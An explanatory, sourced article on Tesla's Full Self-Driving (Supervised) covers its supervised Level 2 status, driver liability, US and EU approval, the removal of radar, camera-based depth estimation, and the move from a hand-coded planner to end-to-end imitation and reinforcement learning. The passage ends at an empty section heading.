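# Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): what it can do, where it is allowed and who is responsible

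## What the system is and what "supervised" means

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system made by Tesla. It uses cameras and an in-car computer to steer, accelerate and brake, and on most roads it can follow a route from one parking space to another. It requires a person in the driver's seat, who remains the driver and must watch the road throughout and take over when something goes wrong.

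Owners first tested the system in 2020, when Tesla called it FSD Beta. In 2024 the company replaced "Beta" with "Supervised", which InsideEVs took as an attempt to clarify that the car still needs human oversight. Since autumn 2026 Tesla has called the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, but it has kept the old name in the United States. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla made the European change after Germany called the old name misleading.

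Despite the name, Tesla states on its US support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Its 2026 release notes, which the software-tracking site Teslascope reproduces, repeat this and add, "Do not become complacent." InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* reported in 2024 that before using the system for the first time, drivers had to click through a warning that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

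### An ordinary trip

Suppose a driver wants to go from home to a shop across town in a Model Y, a Tesla SUV. The steps for this trip come from *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, as of July 2026. Details differ for other models, regions and software versions.

The driver enables the system once, in a menu, while the car is in Park. Before each trip, the cameras must be clean and unobstructed because the system depends on them to detect traffic lights, stop signs and road markings. The driver then enters a destination, touches "Start Self-Driving" on the screen and briefly presses the brake pedal to confirm. If the doors are shut, the seat belt is buckled and the car detects a suitable person in the driver's seat, it shifts into Drive or Reverse and sets off. During a drive, the driver can instead start the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel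 at any speed below 85 mph (140 km/h).

A setting called the speed profile governs how fast the car goes and how often it changes lanes. In the slowest profile, Sloth, the car stays at or below the speed limit. In Standard, it matches the flow of traffic, and in Mad Max, the fastest of the five profiles, it drives faster and changes lanes frequently. The software sets the car's speed using the posted limit, navigation data, the speed of surrounding vehicles and records from other Teslas.

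On the way, the car stops at traffic lights and stop signs, turns left and right, drives through roundabouts, and enters and leaves highways. It changes lanes without asking the driver to confirm. In an example Tesla gives, another vehicle backs out of a driveway on a residential street. The Model Y slows or stops, and if the other vehicle then stops with its rear in the lane, the Model Y steers around it if there is enough room.

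The driver must supervise the system throughout, which is harder than it may sound. Tesla tells drivers never to assume that the system will stop or continue at a given intersection, warns that its behaviour "may appear inconsistent", and leaves the driver responsible for deciding whether to stop or go. The driver has to make the same judgements as in any other car, compare them with what the car is doing, and correct any mistake in the time left. Tesla says this may be necessary on narrow roads with oncoming traffic, in construction zones and at complex intersections. It also warns that, in rare cases, the system may fail to slow or stop properly for a stop sign or red light. The driver may even need to use the steering wheel to cancel a lane change, because the turn signal may have no effect once the manoeuvre has begun.

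A camera in the cabin monitors whether the driver is paying attention. In the newer Model Y, the driver doesn't have to hold the wheel constantly, but the car displays a message to apply slight force to it when the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms. Tesla's manual for older Model S cars, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, requires hands on the wheel throughout. Drivers may not use phones or other handheld devices. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings can't use the system for the rest of the drive, and if nobody takes the wheel, the car turns on its hazard lights and pulls over.

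The driver can disengage the system at any moment by braking, steering or pressing the button on the wheel. The system can also disengage by itself, for instance when something obscures a camera. A chime then sounds, an alert appears on the screen and the driver must steer immediately. Otherwise, the car drives to the shop and looks for a parking space, or pulls over if it detects none, and then shifts into Park. The driver can also choose a kerbside stop in advance.

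### Why so capable a system is still Level 2

Engineers and regulators classify such systems on a scale from 0 to 5 set by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At Level 1, the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both together while the driver watches the road and responds to whatever appears. At Level 3, the system also watches the road under set conditions, and the person may attend to other things but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no person as a backup within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 system works without those limits.

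The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore depends on who watches the road, not on how many manoeuvres the car can perform. A car that only keeps its lane and its distance on a highway is at Level 2, and so is FSD (Supervised), which can drive across a city. A slow shuttle on a fixed route round a business park can be at Level 4, although it does far less, if nobody on board has to supervise it. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, so a record of faultless trips does not raise it. For FSD (Supervised) to reach Level 3, Tesla would have to stop requiring the driver to watch the road, and it has not done so.

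The SAE scale is a technical classification and does not determine legal liability, but legal responsibility broadly follows the same division. The person who must watch the road is the driver, and traffic law applies to the driver. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, even while the software steers, brakes and sets the speed. Tesla likewise tells owners in the manual, "You are driving Model Y at all times." Whether the manufacturer shares the blame after a crash is a separate question that courts have had to rule on.

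Supervised driving assumes that people will keep watching. Drivers who use the system a lot describe why this is difficult. Edmunds, a car-buying guide that runs a 2026 Model Y as a long-term test car, found that FSD works "pretty well, most of the time" and drives better than a typical 16-year-old beginner. Its tester named the need to supervise as the main drawback. In 2025, after driving with version 13, a writer for Teslarati, a site that follows Tesla closely, reported that it was tempting to believe the system could handle everything by itself. These individual impressions prove little about drivers in general, but they come from people who knew the rules and were writing about them.

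How much safety improves with better software depends on how alert drivers remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and that an alert driver misses 1 in 100 of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 25,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every two years. If these long gaps lead drivers to miss a quarter of the mistakes, one still goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles, the same as before. If drivers stay as alert as they were, uncorrected mistakes become 25 times rarer. The real figures could lie between these cases or outside them, and counting the software's mistakes is not enough to tell which.

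The dispute over FSD (Supervised) is about whether a human can reliably supervise a system that rarely makes mistakes, and who is responsible for the damage when both fail.

### Autopilot, FSD (Supervised) and the driverless taxis

Tesla has sold several systems under similar names. Autopilot is older and simpler than FSD (Supervised). Tesla's *About Self-Driving* explains that Autopilot's core function, Autosteer, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla intends Autosteer for multi-lane roads with clear markings, while FSD (Supervised) is for any type of road, including city streets. Both are Level 2 systems.

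The car's menus have made Autopilot harder to tell apart from Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Version 14.3 of the software, which Tesla began distributing in April 2026, changed the label "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving", according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. The manual now lists plain lane-keeping among the "Self-Driving" features, none of which makes the car autonomous.

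Unlike cars running FSD (Supervised), Tesla's driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, says that the newest version of FSD also runs in the taxis, but customers' cars with that version still need a driver (Schock, 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*). The same program can thus count as driver assistance in one car and as automated driving in another, depending on what the company undertakes to do without a human. Tesla has so far offered private owners driverless operation only with the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi. Since November 2026, a limited group of customers has been able to order one with a separate subscription at $299 a month, for use in areas that Tesla sets and can change (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription*). On its October earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving "next year"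 for other customers' cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

### Price, users and software version in late 2026

In October 2026, FSD (Supervised) cost $99 a month in the United States. Until 14 February 2026, customers could also buy it outright, at a price that had peaked at $15,000. Both figures come from Lambert (2026), *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*.

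Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions for the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier. Its report to the US securities regulator gave 1.48 million for the previous quarter. As Lambert notes, Tesla also counts everyone who paid upfront, some of them years ago, as long as the car is active. It excludes only free trials. The definition comes from Musk's 2025 pay package, which includes 10 million active subscriptions as a milestone. Tesla does not disclose how many people pay every month, so the total gives a fair idea of how many cars have the system, but not of how many people use it on a given day.

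More than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter came with FSD, up from 55% in the second, according to Tesla figures reported by Stumpf in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD In North America*. Europe is still a small market by comparison. In October 2026, the system was available in nine EU countries and had more than 100,000 users there, according to Su Yang (苏扬, 2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results.

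The newest major version is 15. Tesla began distributing version 15.0.1 in November 2026, at first only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, and almost none of the fleet had it on 22 November (Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*). A wider release was due by the end of the year. Another software update, 2026.38.6.12, followed on 2 December, but Tessie's *2026.38.6.12 release notes & statistics* gives no release notes for it, so it is unclear what it changed. Most users were probably still driving with version 14 or older. The latest build of version 14 on record, 14.3.13, dates from late October (24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026)).

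Tesla claims that version 15 brings a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, in which a driver has to step in to prevent a crash or a serious violation. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not published the starting figure or the conditions behind it. Without those, nobody outside Tesla can work out how many miles now pass between critical interventions.

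### Approval before or after the sale

Where and when drivers get a new version depends heavily on the law. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and may then sell them without prior approval from any agency. Once the vehicles are on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. Tesla could therefore send FSD to its American customers over the air without first asking NHTSA.

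Tesla put the Cybercab into taxi service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Su Yang reports that NHTSA sent the company 21 requests about how it had certified the vehicle, and granted only 30 days when Tesla asked for more time to reply. The answers were due on 30 October, eight weeks after the service began.

In Europe, by contrast, an authority must examine a vehicle or system and grant it type approval before anyone may use it on the road. For technology that the existing rules do not fit, Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation offers a special route, on which the manufacturer has to show that the new system is at least as safe as the rules demand. Tesla took this route and summarises its submission in *Article 39 - FSD (Supervised) Dashboard*. The submission combines collision statistics from Tesla's fleet with tests on fixed routes in six large European cities, and the company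 concludes that safety is equivalent or better. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, was the first in Europe to approve the system.

Under self-certification, much of the evidence about a new system comes from its use on public roads, where other road users bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Prior approval spares them that, but it delays the benefit if the system does prevent crashes. The burden of proof also falls on different parties. In the United States, NHTSA has to establish that a system already in use has a defect, whereas in Europe Tesla has to make the case for its system before any customer can use it.

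## 2016 to 2023: Tesla drops radar and lets owners test the beta

Tesla began selling its Full Self-Driving package in 2016, four years before any owner could use it on city streets. On 19 October that year, Tesla (2016) announced that every car leaving its factory would have the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The hardware consisted of eight cameras, a forward-facing radar, twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors and a new computer. Most of the software did not exist yet. For a time, the new cars lacked automatic emergency braking, which Teslas with the previous hardware had.

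Musk told reporters that the hardware was sufficient for Level 5, and said he felt "pretty good" about having a Tesla drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Early in 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of highway and parking features, and another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He later sued, and the statements and prices appear in a 2025 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. Tesla does not dispute that it has not yet delivered the cross-country capability. It has upgraded the computer and cameras several times since 2016, and Musk has conceded that people who bought the package with HW3, a later hardware generation, will need a new computer.

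### Tesla removes two kinds of sensor

In September 2016, Tesla was making Autopilot rely more on radar and less on its camera, according to Morris's *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing* (2016). In the October announcement, the company praised radar for working through "heavy rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead". But from 27 April 2021 it built Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without radar, and the Model S and Model X followed in 2022, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*.

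Tesla warned buyers that lane-centring and parking assistance might be limited for some weeks. Claims Journal (2021) reported that NHTSA had stopped listing the affected cars as having four recommended safety technologies, including forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and that the magazine Consumer Reports had withdrawn its "Top Pick" label from the Model 3. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, then tested the camera-only version and confirmed its top award for the Model 3. NECN reported that Consumer Reports restored its label because of those tests. The tests were independent evidence that cameras could replace radar for emergency braking and collision warnings, which is a much narrower task than driving across a city.

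In October 2022, Tesla also began leaving ultrasonic sensors out of Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, and it planned to do the same with the Model S and Model X in 2023 (Hope, 2022, *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot*). Green Car Reports noted that new cars temporarily came without parking assistance, automatic parking and Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. For the second time in 18 months, customers received cars that could do less than slightly older ones while Tesla finished the software.

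### How cameras recover distance

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so software has to work out the distance. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height h = f × H / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a 1.8-metre adult 50 metres away and a 0.9-metre child 25 metres away both appear 36 pixels tall. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that makes 3D camera systems, used much the same example in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* to explain why inferring distance from a picture can go wrong.

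Comparing views from two cameras can resolve the ambiguity. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift in pixels is f × B / Z, where B is the distance between the cameras. If the cameras are 10 centimetres apart, an object 50 metres away shifts by only 2 pixels, and a one-pixel error would put its estimated distance at 33 or 100 metres. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla's front cameras are too close together for this method.

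As the car moves, its cameras see the scene from new positions. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 7.5 metres in half a second. If the adult and the child in the example stand still, the adult's image grows from 36 to 42 pixels in that time and the child's from 36 to 51. Software that tracks how far the car has moved can therefore tell them apart. This is harder when the other object is also moving, because the rate of growth depends on closing speed divided by distance. A vehicle 50 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second grows in the image at the same rate as a vehicle half its size, 25 metres away and closing at 7.5 metres per second.

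The software therefore also has to account for how large things usually are. Engineers train a neural network to estimate distance from cues such as the apparent size of a car and the perspective of the road, using videos in which the distances are known. Weinberger thought Tesla probably relied on this method. It works best for objects that resemble those in the training data.

Radar supplied some of the known distances used to train the network that replaced it. In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's AI chief, described one million ten-second videos that the company had labelled using neural networks, radar data and human checks. The labelling software could use later frames to correct its estimates for earlier ones, which a car on the road can't do. Tesla then ran the new network silently in customers' cars, where more than 200 triggers picked out difficult scenes and disagreements,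 for instance between cameras and radar. Engineers corrected the errors, added data and repeated the process seven times, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

Tesla Autopilot team member Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, explained why even a good distance estimate for each pixel does not give a car a usable map of its surroundings. The estimates became inconsistent farther from the car, so straight walls came out wavy, and a handful of pixels near the horizon had to represent a long stretch of road. Tesla addressed these problems with the occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates the probability that each one is occupied.

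The network first corrects the eight camera images for small differences in how the cameras are mounted and extracts features from each image. It then looks up the relevant features in all the images at once for each location in the three-dimensional space. It also estimates how the occupied blocks are moving by aligning the results with earlier ones. Each calculation takes about 10 milliseconds.

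This network can detect that an object is in the way without recognising what it is. Elluswamy gave the example of a pickup truck that looked like a fence. Another of Tesla's networks classified the truck correctly while it was moving, but no longer classified it as a vehicle after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. The occupancy network can detect the obstacle in either case, because a fence and a truck both fill space. Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) reported that Tesla used this network to replace the ultrasonic sensors when it dropped them.

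### What radar and lidar measure

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo that returns after a third of a microsecond came from 50 metres away. If the object is moving towards or away from the car, the frequency of the echo also shifts, so radar can measure relative speed without comparing successive images. Fog, rain and dust scatter the waves very little.

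Ordinary automotive radar is much worse at measuring direction. Nearby surfaces can also reflect its signal like mirrors, so it registers objects where there are none. A bridge or a metal manhole cover may return a strong echo even though the car can safely drive under or over it. Lidar uses laser pulses instead of radio waves and produces a far more detailed three-dimensional picture, day or night. It costs more than a camera and works less well in dense fog. It also can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so cars with lidar carry cameras too.

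### The dispute over cameras alone

Cost was part of Tesla's case from the start. Fortune (2016) noted that leaving out lidar could save money in the short term, although heavy investment was expected to bring lidar's price down. Weinberger pointed out that because cameras are so cheap, Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect driving data from hundreds of thousands of customers, whereas competitors have gathered theirs with small fleets of expensive vehicles. Karpathy added that competitors used lidar together with detailed maps, which somebody has to make and update for every street. A system that works from live video alone could in principle drive anywhere.

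Karpathy and Musk also argued that cameras could be enough because people drive by sight. Musk has said that roads are built for eyes and brains, and that cameras and neural networks are the equivalent. Human driving shows that visual information can be enough to drive as well as people do, provided that software interprets it as well as a person would. It does not show that Tesla's software can do so, and people relying on sight also crash in fog.

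Musk's most repeated argument for dropping radar is about conflicting measurements. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked in an April 2021 post, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021). Two months later, Karpathy said that Tesla's vision system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now adding noise. He showed selected examples in which cameras alone did better than the older combination of cameras and radar.

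Suppose a camera system misses one hazard in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, and that their errors are unrelated. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects a hazard misses only one in 100,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. A car that brakes only when both detect a hazard avoids most false alarms, but it misses about 11 hazards in 1,000, more than with either sensor alone. Adding a poor radar can therefore make a car worse if engineers combine the readings badly. A better method weights each sensor according to the conditions, for example by relying more on radar in fog.

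Many engineers outside Tesla favor combining different kinds of sensors. Marc Pollefeys, who has worked on camera-based driving at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that three different sensors are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Eight cameras offer less protection, because low sun or heavy fog can impair several of them together. He also doubted that more data would turn a system that mostly works into one that almost never fails, since "Making 10 times fewer mistakes is a gigantic effort."

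Tesla engineers also objected to removing radar, according to a 2023 Washington Post report summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Musk's position had been less absolute than his slogan. Around the time of the removal, he complained mainly about the quality of the radar and thought that a high-resolution unit would improve the system.

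False alarms continued after Tesla dropped radar. In 2022, NHTSA was investigating complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The inquiry involved more than 400,000 vehicles, according to *Countering the ‘Phantom Braking’ Phenomenon* (Marenko, 2022). Marenko runs a radar company and has an interest in the subject, but radar can't be the cause in the later cars because Tesla had removed it from its North American Model 3 and Model Y during 2021.

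In August 2025, Musk went further and said that lidar and radar reduce safety. Teslarati reported that he also said taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, "can't drive on highways" because their sensors conflict. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing its cars on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Electrek agreed that badly combined sensor data causes problems, but argued that other companies appeared to be solving them.

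Tesla had good reasons to drop the radar it was using in 2021, but they don't show that a camera-only car is safer than one with cameras and a modern radar or lidar. Showing that would require comparing the two under the same conditions. The camera-only design is weakest in poor visibility, because software can't recover details the camera never captured. Crashes in glare and fog later led to a US investigation.

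### Networks for perception, code for planning

In the early beta, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and a largely hand-coded planning program decided what the car should do. Tesla's engineers explained both at AI Day, a technical presentation in August 2021 (pharath has published an unofficial transcript).

At first, Tesla's networks analysed each camera image separately, and other software combined the results. This worked badly when a large vehicle extended across as many as five of the eight images. By 2021, one network merged all the images into a single three-dimensional model of lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and other vehicles, with their positions and speeds. It also kept a memory of what the cameras had recorded, adding new information about every 27 milliseconds so that a car hidden behind another did not vanish from the model. The network also added information each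 time the car had travelled a certain distance, because otherwise it might have lost track of a lane marking while waiting at a red light.

The planner then worked out the car's path. If the car had to make two lane changes before a left turn, the planner might test an early lane change that required hard braking, then a later one that avoided the braking but risked missing the turn. It simulated thousands of such manoeuvres in a very short time and chose one by weighing safety, comfort and the chance of making the turn. A second step smoothed the chosen path, planning about 10 seconds ahead.

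Tesla predicted what other drivers would do by running the same planner for their vehicles. On a narrow street with parked cars, an oncoming driver might give way or keep going, so the software prepared for both. In one example, the Tesla began to pull over for a fast oncoming car, then continued when the other driver yielded.

This division let engineers check whether a mistake came from the networks missing something or the planner making a bad choice. But the planner needed suitable rules and penalties for every kind of situation, and Ashok Elluswamy, who led the planning team, said that the search would be very hard to scale up to places with less orderly traffic. In a parking example he gave, a standard search algorithm examined about 400,000 possible steps before it found a way into the space. Giving it a navigation route to follow reduced that to 22,000, and using a neural network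 to guide the search reduced it to 288. Tesla already intended to give neural networks a larger role in planning, and in 2024 it replaced most of the hand-written driving code with a single network.

### Owners become testers

Tesla released the beta to a small group of selected owners in October 2020. Version 9, which followed in July 2021, was the first to work without radar, and the package cost $10,000 at the time, according to IEEE Spectrum. From autumn 2021, Tesla admitted more owners based on a Safety Score, starting with those who scored highest. It calculated the score from habits such as hard braking, sharp turns and following other cars too closely.

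Starting with careful drivers was a reasonable way to limit the danger. But because these people drove unusually well, at least while Tesla was scoring them, the early results were a poor guide to how the beta would perform with other drivers. According to Elluswamy, about 100,000 Teslas had the software in June 2022. By February 2023, about 363,000 had it or were about to receive it.

Much of the public's evidence of how the beta performed came from videos that owners posted online. Some were impressive, such as a customer's drive through dense San Francisco neighbourhoods that Elluswamy showed at the start of his 2022 talk. After the release of version 9, IEEE Spectrum described others that showed cars lurching into highways or failing to detect concrete pillars in the middle of the road.

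A video of this kind can show that a given version made a particular manoeuvre or mistake on a particular road, but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful or alarming trips went unrecorded. Owners could choose an easy route, or keep returning to a difficult junction until something went wrong. When the driver took over, viewers could not tell whether the car would have corrected itself.

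In October 2016, Tesla released a film of a Model X driving through Californian streets, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". The film left out that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand and that drivers had intervened during test runs, as Elluswamy later testified. A test car had also crashed into a fence while trying to park with nobody at the wheel. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports his testimony, including his explanation that the film was meant to show what was possible to build, not what customers could use.

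### The recall of February 2023

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it was concerned about how the beta behaved in four situations and asked the company to file a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. The recall covered all 362,758 cars that had the beta or were due to receive it. The chronology is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which contains the information Tesla submitted.

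The agency was concerned that cars might drive through an intersection late in a yellow light, or stop too briefly at a stop sign, particularly when no one else was around. It was also concerned that cars might leave a turn-only lane to continue straight ahead. The last concern was the car's speed where the limit changes, which depended partly on the speed offset, a setting drivers could use to let the car exceed the limit it had detected.

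Tesla wrote that in rare circumstances such manoeuvres "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". NHTSA warned in its own notice that the cars might go straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane or fail to stop completely at a stop sign, according to AARP's *Tesla Recalls More Than 360,000 Vehicles Over Potential Crash Risk*.

Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be connected with the four behaviours and knew of no injuries or deaths. The claims are a poor measure of how often the problems occurred, since few drivers would file one after their car rolled past a stop sign. The absence of known injuries is more reassuring, but it reflects drivers' corrections as well as the software's behaviour.

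The remedy was a free over-the-air software update. Tesla said it would improve how the beta handled the four situations, but gave no figures in its filing to verify the improvement. Tesla used a software update again in December 2023, when it recalled about two million cars over how Autopilot kept drivers attentive.

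## 2024: one neural network takes over the driving

In early 2024, Tesla released version 12, which replaced the hand-written planner for city streets with a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Tesla wrote in the release notes that it had trained the network on millions of video clips and removed more than 300,000 lines of code, according to Drive Tesla Canada.

Musk had demonstrated an unfinished version in 2023. At a roundabout, the Model S waited for two approaching cars to pass and then drove on, although Tesla's engineers had written no code for roundabouts. InsideEVs also reported that the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping.

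Engineers call such a network end-to-end because it covers everything between the image and the command. Some conventional software seems to have remained, however. Tesla's notes for version 13, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), list a redesigned "controller" for more accurate tracking, so a separate program probably still helped the car follow the path the network chose.

### Why Tesla gave up the planner

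Keeping perception and planning separate had made mistakes easier to trace, but Tesla's engineers found it very hard to write down what people want from a driver. Elluswamy explained this problem in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk to computer-vision researchers, using the example of a large puddle on a two-way road that the car could avoid only by entering the oncoming lane.

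In a hand-written planner, engineers assign a penalty to each option. If driving through the puddle has a penalty of 5 points and entering the oncoming lane has a penalty of 100, the car always drives through the water. If engineers lower the second penalty to 3, the car avoids the puddle, but it may also enter the oncoming lane before a blind bend. They then have to add penalties for visibility, water depth and the speed of oncoming traffic, and more for the next unusual scene. A network can instead learn from how people handled similar scenes, without anyone assigning a number to each consideration.

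Elluswamy also said that information gets lost between separate programs. Perception software may give only a 55% probability that a shape is a pedestrian, but if it outputs just "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", the planner can't take the uncertainty into account. In a research tutorial, Li (2024) listed as a related advantage of end-to-end driving that the car may still plan a safe path when the part of the network that detects objects has missed one. A single network can also respond after a predictable delay, whereas a separate planner may search for longer in a complicated scene.

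### Choosing clips and copying drivers

Tesla's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati. The company can't store that much video, and most of it shows nothing unusual, so Tesla uses triggers to pick out clips, as it did when it replaced radar. Some triggers are explicit rules, and others are small networks that detect particular situations. Tesla also compares its driving network's predictions with what happened and keeps cases where the two differ.

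People then judge the driving. According to Walter Isaacson's account of the early work, reproduced on a forum page titled *Cars that learn from humans*, the material amounted to 10 million video frames by early 2023. Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded how well the drivers had handled each situation. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on clips of such driving. In May 2026, the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026) reported that hundreds of workers in a Utah office were doing similar work for Tesla, annotating good and bad driving by cars using FSD.

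In the next step, called imitation learning, the network is trained to predict what the human driver did. Each clip contains the camera images, the car's speed and route, and the driver's steering and acceleration. The training program compares the network's output with the driver's action and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the difference. In the simplest version, it minimises the average of (a − p)², where a is the driver's action and p is the prediction. If the driver braked at 2 metres per second squared, a prediction of 1 gives a squared error of 1, and a prediction of no braking gives 4. Tesla has not published its formula, which is probably more elaborate.

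This is difficult because the network takes in far more data than it puts out. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of video and other input come to about two billion tokens, or small units of data, from which the network has to produce roughly two numbers, for steering and acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn a pattern that is only accidentally connected with the right action. For instance, drivers at red lights often stop behind other cars, so a network might learn to stop for the cars and then fail to stop at a red light with nobody ahead. Engineers need clips of empty junctions to prevent this.

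### Where copying falls short

Human drivers do not always set a good example. When the car rolled past the stop sign in Musk's demonstration, Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people fully stop at such signs. At that rate, about five in 1,000 randomly chosen stop-sign clips would show the full stop that the law requires. Rolling stops were also among the behaviours that led to the February 2023 recall. Tesla can select the rare clips of full stops, but its workers then have to reject driving that most people would consider normal.

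Carrier Management reported that the cars in the Utah clips often exceeded the speed limit. The network may have copied this from drivers too, but that is less clear because FSD's own speed settings can allow speeding. Tesla collects many of these clips because something went wrong, so they do not show how common speeding is.

Rare situations are another problem, because even a large collection may contain few examples of them. Some of the Utah clips showed cars hitting cats, dogs or deer, sometimes without braking first. In a highway clip that Elluswamy showed, however, the car ahead began to spin, and the Tesla braked at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. Together, the clips show that the network can handle an unusual danger well but doesn't do so reliably.

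Small errors can also build up. The training clips mostly show cars in sensible positions, because competent people were driving them. If the network steers slightly too far to the right, the next images come from a position that is rare in the clips. Its next prediction is then likely to be worse, which can take the car even farther from the positions it was trained on.

Suppose a network makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 steps and a trip consists of 1,000 steps. If the car recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course. If it never recovers, a mistake on the first step affects all 1,000, a mistake on the second affects 999, and so on, so the average is about (1,000 + 999 + … + 1) / 10,000, or 50 steps. Doubling the length of the trip doubles the first average but nearly quadruples the second. Real networks fall somewhere in between, because some clips show people drifting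 and correcting themselves.

A network can predict human actions very accurately on recorded clips and still drive badly, because the next image in a recording is the same whatever the network outputs. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of the problems he discussed, and said excellent results on recordings may not carry over to the road.

### Simulated roads and rewards

Tesla built a simulator, itself a neural network, that shows the driving network the results of its own actions. The simulator learns from recordings what the cameras are likely to show after a given action. Clips of poor driving are useful too, because the simulator also has to show what happens after a bad decision. The driving network chooses an action, the simulator generates the next video frames for all eight cameras at once, and the cycle repeats.

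Engineers can use this to replay old failures with new software. In one example, an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian who emerged from behind a car. In the replay, a newer version began to move aside much sooner. Engineers can also alter a recording, for instance so that a vehicle that had stayed in its lane cuts in front of the Tesla. But the method depends on the simulator being accurate. If a generated pedestrian moves in a way that real people don't, the network may learn the wrong response. Elluswamy showed convincing examples but gave no figures for how closely simulated results match those on the road.

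The simulator also makes reinforcement learning possible. The network tries different actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well, instead of learning to match a human driver. Elluswamy described letting the car drive in simulation for a very long time while checking that it doesn't collide with anything.

Tesla's notes for version 13, from December 2024, mentioned improved "reward predictions" for avoiding collisions. The notes for version 14.3.1, from April 2026, are more explicit and describe an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage (reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7*, 2026). Tesla focused this training on harder examples involving small animals and added rewards for acting early to avoid danger. For complicated traffic lights, it used difficult cases from customers' cars.

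Reinforcement learning can in principle correct habits that the network copied from people, since a rolling stop can lose points however common it is. But engineers have to set the scores, which brings back part of the difficulty Tesla wanted to escape. If a collision loses 1,000 points and each second of delay loses 1, a manoeuvre that saves five seconds is worthwhile whenever the risk of a collision is below 1 in 200, so the car would drive dangerously. To reduce the acceptable risk to one in a million, engineers would have to set the penalty at 5 million points, and the car might then hesitate whenever the simulator showed the slightest danger. Tesla has not disclosed the scores it uses.

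### Harder to inspect than code

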